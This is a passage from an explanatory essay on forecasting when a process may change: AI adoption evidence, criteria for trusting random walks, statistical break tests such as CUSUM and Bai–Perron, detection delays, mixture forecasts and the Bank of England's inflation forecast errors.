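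Early figures on AI use can support either side. A survey in August 2024 by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. The internet and the personal computer had spread more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most of these people seldom used it. The economists estimated that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI also cost less to adopt than the earlier technologies, because people could use it on computers and phones they already owned.

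Evidence from real work gives their view some support. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark trends with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. He extrapolates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, requiring 80% success instead of 50%. This is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

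The gap is probably smaller than these ratios suggest. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a different index, and some tasks inside a company may be impossible or too vague for anyone to complete. If 15% of tasks were like that, a model that completed 90% of the others would complete only 76.5% of all tasks, and couldn't meet an 80% standard however short the tasks were. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument.

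The strongest evidence against a uniformly slow pace comes from AI research and mathematics. If METR is right about Anthropic, the company reorganised its work around AI fast enough to double its rate of progress within about a year. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon told Quanta Magazine (2026) that AI models are "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done". But AI companies know the technology better than other organisations do, and mathematicians can check a proof without changing a law, a supply chain or a hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the many organisations that can't test a new method so easily.

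ChatGPT was released only four years ago. Four years after Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, hardly any factories used electric motors, and a forecaster counting those that did couldn't have told whether the switch would take ten years or forty.

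## How can a forecaster tell which kind of case this is?

Counts alone, like those of electric motors in the 1880s, seldom show whether the process behind them is about to change, so it helps to ask what produces the numbers and who might want to change it:

1. Does someone profit by removing whatever is predictable?
2. Is the quantity a sum of many small contributions?
3. Could new knowledge change the mechanism behind the counts, and has anyone reason to seek it?
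4. Is the horizon short compared with the time such a change takes?
5. Has the method passed hindcasts, with errors of the size it stated?

A "yes" is a reason to trust a random walk or a base rate, except on the third question, where it is a warning. Nobody has tested these questions as a set, and they are easier to choose now that we know which forecasts failed. The answers also don't add up to a score, because one bad answer can outweigh four good ones.

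### Competition and many small causes

Traders tend to remove patterns in share prices by acting on them, as they did with published predictors, and they will do the same to patterns that future discoveries create. *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) gives a possible example from currencies. Until about 1990, the gap between British and American interest rates tracked the pound's swings against the dollar somewhat better than a random walk did, but the advantage then seems to have disappeared.

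A central bank can have a similar effect without seeking a profit. If it raises interest rates whenever it foresees inflation, most of the remaining inflation is inflation it didn't foresee.

A random-looking record doesn't prove that anyone is competing. Norton points out that share prices could also follow a random walk if traders were completely inept and bought and sold on a whim. The difference matters for forecasts because trading on whims might develop a pattern that nobody corrects, while competition tends to remove new patterns as they appear.

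The second question matters because many small contributions make a steadier total than a few large ones, but only if they are mostly independent. Suppose 100 contributions each have a standard deviation of 1. If they are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 10. If every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the sum's standard deviation is 33, because the contributions cancel out less. A forecaster should therefore look for causes that affect all the contributions at once, such as a fall in house prices or a glut of solar panels.

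### Can the process change in time to matter?

The third question is what the counts depend on. The old rate of solving conjectures depended on people doing the mathematics, so a machine that could do mathematics would change it. By 2022, several companies were trying to build one. Rail overruns depend much less on engineering knowledge, and the sponsors who benefit from low estimates have little reason to look for ways to prevent overruns.

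Trends in technology costs already include the effects of past discoveries. For such a trend, the forecaster should ask whether the search for new discoveries is about to change, for instance because of a large increase in research.

A possible change also matters more over a longer horizon. British unemployment shifted to a new pattern three times between 1860 and 2011, or about once in 50 years. If the chance of a shift is 2% a year, the chance of at least one is 10% over five years and 45% over thirty. An average of past data could therefore be a reasonable basis for next year's forecast but a poor one for a pension plan.

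The time new knowledge takes to have a large effect can range from about a year, as with HIV drugs, to forty years, as with electricity in factories. Even a trend that includes the effects of discovery may hold only for a limited time. Farmer and Lafond mention studies that found the rate of improvement in computing rose over long periods. They suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only over 50 years or less.

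### What a good record looks like

A method can seem accurate on average while being wrong for years at a time. In Rossi's data, the Federal Reserve's forecasts of American inflation were too low in the 1970s and then too high for two decades after 1980. These errors partly cancel when averaged over the whole period. A forecaster should look at hindcast errors in chronological order and check that the method stayed reasonably accurate through at least one earlier upheaval. Someone in Deutsch's 400-year empire could have had a perfect record without ever having forecast through an upheaval.

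Rossi argues that forecasters should test a method's forecasts for changes in accuracy instead of testing its parameters for breaks. Parameters can change without making the forecasts worse, for instance if two changes offset each other. Forecasts can also get worse while the parameters of interest stay the same, because something else has become more volatile.

The size of the errors matters as much as their average. A cost forecast that misses by 40% is acceptable if the forecaster gave a range of ±50%, but not if the range was ±10%.

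### Six forecasts

The table applies the five questions to six forecasts. The last column gives a starting point, which a forecaster can adjust for anything else known about the case.

| Forecast | Does someone profit by removing patterns? | Many small contributions? | Could new knowledge change the process? | Short horizon? | Passed hindcasts? | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index next month | Yes | Mostly, except in crashes | Yes, but traders react quickly | Yes | Yes for direction, no for extremes | Random walk with recent volatility |
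| Share returns over 30 years | Only weakly | Yes | Yes | No | Too few separate periods | Average across many countries, with a wide range |
| Solar panel prices in ten years | No | Partly, but gluts affect every maker | Yes, and the trend includes past discoveries | Fairly | Yes, with widened ranges | Random walk with drift |
| Cost of a rail project | No | Mostly, but one bad tunnel can dominate | Only a little | Yes | Yes on average, with large individual errors | Past overruns |
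| Time to solve a given open problem | No | No, one idea may be enough | Yes, and it already has | No | Not since AI began solving them | Mixture of the old rate and a much higher one |
| Global catastrophe this century | No | No | Yes, in both directions | No | Impossible to test | Separate estimates for each danger, with wide ranges |

Forecasters use similar models for share prices and solar prices, but for different reasons. Competition gives the share forecaster reason to expect unpredictable price changes even if the record is short. The solar forecaster has no such reason and relies much more on hindcasts, so a run of large errors should make her doubt her model sooner.

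Competition helps much less with the 30-year share forecast, which depends mainly on the drift. Investors can demand a higher or lower return without leaving anyone an easy profit, so competition does little to keep the drift constant.

### Statistical tests for a break

Forecasters can also look for breaks in the numbers themselves. The standard method for an existing record comes from the economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron, who published it in 1998. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, explain how it works:

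1. Divide the record in two at every allowed date, and fit the model separately to each part.
2. Find the date at which the two parts differ most, and check whether a record without a break would often show so large a difference by chance.
3. If it wouldn't, test for a second break, then a third, and stop when another break adds nothing significant.

Researchers usually allow up to five breaks. Each test can give a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of the five tests, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%.

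Each part usually has to contain at least 15% of the observations, because a model fitted to a few points is unreliable. In a 40-year record, the test therefore can't find a break in the last six years, the years that matter most to a forecaster.

CUSUM (cumulative sum) is designed to detect a change as the data arrive. Suppose a cost has been falling by 10% a year, and a forecaster wants to know if the fall has sped up to 20%. (Both figures are changes in the logarithm of the cost, to keep the arithmetic simple.) Each year she adds that year's fall to a running score and subtracts 15 points, which is halfway between the two trends. If the score drops below zero, she resets it to zero. On average, the score loses 5 points a year under the old trend, so it keeps returning to zero, but gains 5 points a year under the new one. She concludes that the trend has changed when the score reaches a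 threshold she has chosen.

Another check is calibration: 80% ranges should contain about 80% of the outcomes. *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) tested monthly forecasts for four regions during the upheaval of 2020. The 80% ranges from an ordinary model contained only 54% of the outcomes, and those from a model with a fixed adjustment for the break contained 66%. If a forecaster makes 20 independent forecasts with sound 80% ranges, 12 or fewer of the ranges will contain the outcome only about 3% of the time. Checking calibration can therefore reveal a break quickly when many forecasts fall due together, but someone who makes one forecast a year would need 20 years to collect that many.

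A forecaster can also check how errors grow with the horizon. If they grow faster than the random-walk formula allows, the drift has probably been changing. A simpler check is to look for runs of errors with the same sign. If each error is equally likely to be positive or negative, five in a row will all have the same sign about one time in sixteen.

All these tests can give false alarms. *Optimal break tests for large linear time series models* (2025) examined models relating American economic growth and industrial production to oil prices. A standard test found breaks, but a more robust test gave mixed results.

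Avoiding false alarms makes real breaks harder to find. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue in *A new approach for detecting shifts in forecast accuracy* that the usual tests put so much weight on avoiding false alarms that they often miss breaks in small samples. They designed a test for central banks that also accounts for the harm of missing a break. Likewise, a forecaster whose late warning could lead to deaths should tolerate more false alarms than one updating a sales forecast.

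### How long detection takes

Even a good test needs a lot of data to detect a change in drift. Suppose shares return 6% a year more than a safe investment, with a volatility of 16%. After n years, the standard error of the average is 16/√n. For the average to be two standard errors from zero, an investor needs

n = (2 × 16 / 6)² ≈ 28 years

For the cost that started falling by 20% a year instead of 10%, with a volatility of 0.15 and uncorrelated steps, the wait is

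n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.10)² = 9 years

Both figures are optimistic because a real change has only about a 50% chance of passing the test by then, since luck is as likely to make the measured average too low as too high. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 57 years for the shares and 18 for the cost. If yearly shocks carry over as strongly as Farmer and Lafond assumed, the nine years for the cost would become about 17.

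CUSUM does no better. With a threshold of 56 points, the forecaster would have a false alarm about once a century and would take about ten years on average to detect the faster fall. Raising the threshold to 105 points would reduce false alarms to one in a thousand years but double the average delay to 20 years.

The delay depends on how much the old and new distributions differ, as the review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same theory to the much easier problem of finding where a language model starts making things up. In that problem, each token supplies about 3.5 units of evidence on average. By the same measure, a year of the cost record supplies 0.10²/(2 × 0.15²), or about 0.22 units, so one token supplies about as much evidence as 16 years of cost data.

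Monthly prices wouldn't help much in estimating drift, because the estimate depends only on the first and last values. But frequent data do help in estimating volatility. If daily share movements become twice as large, a month of trading is usually enough to detect the change.

Watching many similar cases also helps. If a disease kills 10% of patients and a new drug halves that rate, a doctor with ten patients a year may not notice for a long time, but a hospital group with 2,000 would expect 100 fewer deaths in the first year.

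The Bank of England's *Learning from forecast errors* describes the same difficulty in practice. The Bank checks 16 quarters of errors at a time and uses a stricter threshold because it repeats the test often. Its forecasts of wage growth one and two years ahead were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low afterwards. But 16 quarters is four years, and forecasters have to set budgets and interest rates in the meantime.

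### Mixing the old rate with a new one

A forecaster who suspects a break doesn't have to choose between the old model and a new one. Suppose hackers have broken into companies of a certain kind in 2% of past years. New hacking tools have appeared, and the forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that they have raised the rate to 20% a year. For one such company, the chance of an attack next year is

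0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

The new rate contributes 4 of those 5.6 points, even though the forecaster thinks it probably doesn't apply. Ignoring an unlikely break can therefore make a forecast much too low.

If hackers attack the company that year, the chance that the rate has risen becomes 4/5.6, or about 71%, and the forecast for the following year rises to 15%. If the year is quiet, the chance that the rate has risen falls only to about 17%. A quiet year is much weaker evidence than an attack because it is likely under both rates (98% under the old one and 80% under the new).

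For longer periods, the forecaster should calculate the result under each rate and then average the results, weighted by the probability of each rate. Over ten years, the chance of at least one attack is 18% at the old rate and 89% at the new one, which gives a weighted average of 32%. Treating 5.6% as a fixed yearly rate would give 44%, which is too high because, if the rate has risen, several of the attacks are likely to hit the same company.

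A forecaster can mix random walks in the same way. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the logarithm of a cost will keep falling by 0.10 a year and a 20% chance that it will fall by 0.20. With a volatility of 0.15, the standard deviation after ten years is 0.62, compared with 0.47 if they were sure of the drift.

### Is the 20% more than a guess?

Deutsch would probably object that the 20% has no basis. The 2% comes from a record, but no explanation implies that the chance of a break is 20% rather than 3% or 70%. The new rate is also a guess, and the tools' real effect may be something nobody has imagined. Hendry's doubts about assigning probabilities to every possible break support this objection.

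One reply is to leave out the 20% and give conditional forecasts, such as "2% if the old methods still work, and 20% if the new tools spread". Popper allowed such predictions, and people can test them even if nobody could foresee which condition would hold. For example, the Bank of England's August 2021 forecast of inflation at the end of 2022 was 8.2 percentage points too low. The Bank's staff later put the actual energy prices, interest rates and other conditions into one of its models. According to that model, 5.7 points of the error came from the conditions the forecast had assumed.

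Someone who has to buy insurance or set a budget still needs to decide how likely each condition is. A range shows how much the decision depends on that judgement. The table repeats the hacking forecast for three initial chances of a break:

| Initial chance of a break | Forecast for next year | After one attack | After attacks in two successive years | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
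| 5% | 2.9% | 8% | 17% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 15% | 19% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11% | 18% | 20% | 4.1% |

At first the highest forecast is nearly four times the lowest. After two attacks the forecasts almost agree, so the initial guess matters less as evidence comes in. If the forecaster can watch 50 similar companies, one year may be enough to tell which rate applies, since she would expect one attack at the old rate and ten at the new one.

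However, updating can only shift weight among the rates the forecaster has listed. If the real rate is 60%, the forecast will approach 20% and stay there. Even at the 20% rate, there is only about a 6% chance of attacks in three or more years out of five. A forecaster who saw that many should look for a new explanation instead of just adjusting the weights. Deutsch is right on this point, because the calculation can't produce an idea that nobody has had.

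### Forecasts that adapt after a break

The simplest way to adapt is to give recent data more weight, but discarding old data loses information. In *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows*, Pesaran and Pick (2011) studied a random walk whose drift changes. They compared forecasts based on the whole record with an average of many forecasts, each based on data from a different starting date onward. The most recent steps enter every forecast in the average, so they count most, but older steps still have some influence.

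The table shows the average squared error in forecasting the next step when the record has 100 steps and the drift changed ten steps ago. Unavoidable noise contributes 1 to each error, and the size of the break is in standard deviations of a step.

| Size of break | Whole record | Last ten steps only | Average over starting dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
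| 0.4 | 1.14 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 0.75 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 1.10 | 1.48 |

Averaging adds almost no error if there was no break, and it removes a good part of the error if there was a large one. Using only the last ten steps works better after a large break, but the forecaster has to know when the break happened. When Pesaran and Pick estimated the date with Bai and Perron's method, averaging did better for every break they tried that was smaller than one standard deviation. The change from a 10% to a 20% fall in costs, with a volatility of 0.15, is a break of 0.67 standard deviations.

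The benefit was smaller on real data. Averaging had the lowest overall error for weekly returns on 20 share-index futures, but often not by a statistically significant margin. In *Forecasting in the presence of recent structural change*, Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2010) also found that averaging helped in many cases, both in simulations and on many British and American economic series. It did little harm when changes were small or rare. In *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (2013), they considered watching for a break and then combining a model fitted to the whole record with one fitted to the period since the break, which is close to the mixture in the hacking example.

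How much past data a forecaster should use changes over time. *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks* (Kapetanios, Price and Stone, 2015) found that shortly after the 2008 crash it was best to ignore almost all data more than three years old. By 2015 it was better to use a longer record again. *Adaptive forecasting in the presence of recent and ongoing structural change* (Giraitis, Kapetanios and Price, 2014) found that giving older data less weight also helps while change is still under way, but that choosing how fast to reduce that weight is crucial.

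A method that uses the whole record can handle a recent break better than one that uses only recent data. In *SynForecast*'s tests on artificial series, a neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by earlier jumps in level but did badly if the jump fell within those months. A smoothing method that used the whole record lost a little accuracy after any jump six or more months old, but it handled a six-month-old jump far better than the other methods did.

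A forecaster can also learn from breaks in other series. *postshock* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, describes adjusting a forecast by the effects of similar past shocks on those series. These shocks form a reference class of breaks, which could help the forecaster estimate the size of a new one before much data has arrived from the series itself. As with other reference classes, it is difficult to decide which past cases are similar.

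The surge in British inflation after 2021 tested fast updating. In *A Novel Approach to Forecasting after Large Forecast Errors*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry assume that a run of growing errors in the same direction probably signals a sudden shift. After a large error, they correct the next forecast by the amount of the miss. They then test whether the miss looks more like a passing shock, a lasting change in level or a new trend, and adjust the model to match. Inflation rose to over 9% in 2022, but their method made only seven large errors during the episode. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, conclude that the Bank's slow reactions contributed to its errors and that rapid updating would have improved its forecasts substantially.

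The comparison favours the new method somewhat, because its designers already knew about the surge. The Bank's record is also better than its worst errors suggest. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), the Bank's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks. In the Bank's own figures for 2015 to 2025, the typical error one year ahead was 37% larger for a random walk than for the Bank's published forecasts.

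In INET Oxford's *Bank of England mis-forecasts spur development of new methods*, Castle describes the new forecasts as very accurate "other than immediately after each unmodelled shift". A forecaster can accept that exception for monthly inflation, because another figure arrives a few weeks later, but a global catastrophe could leave no chance to correct the first large error.
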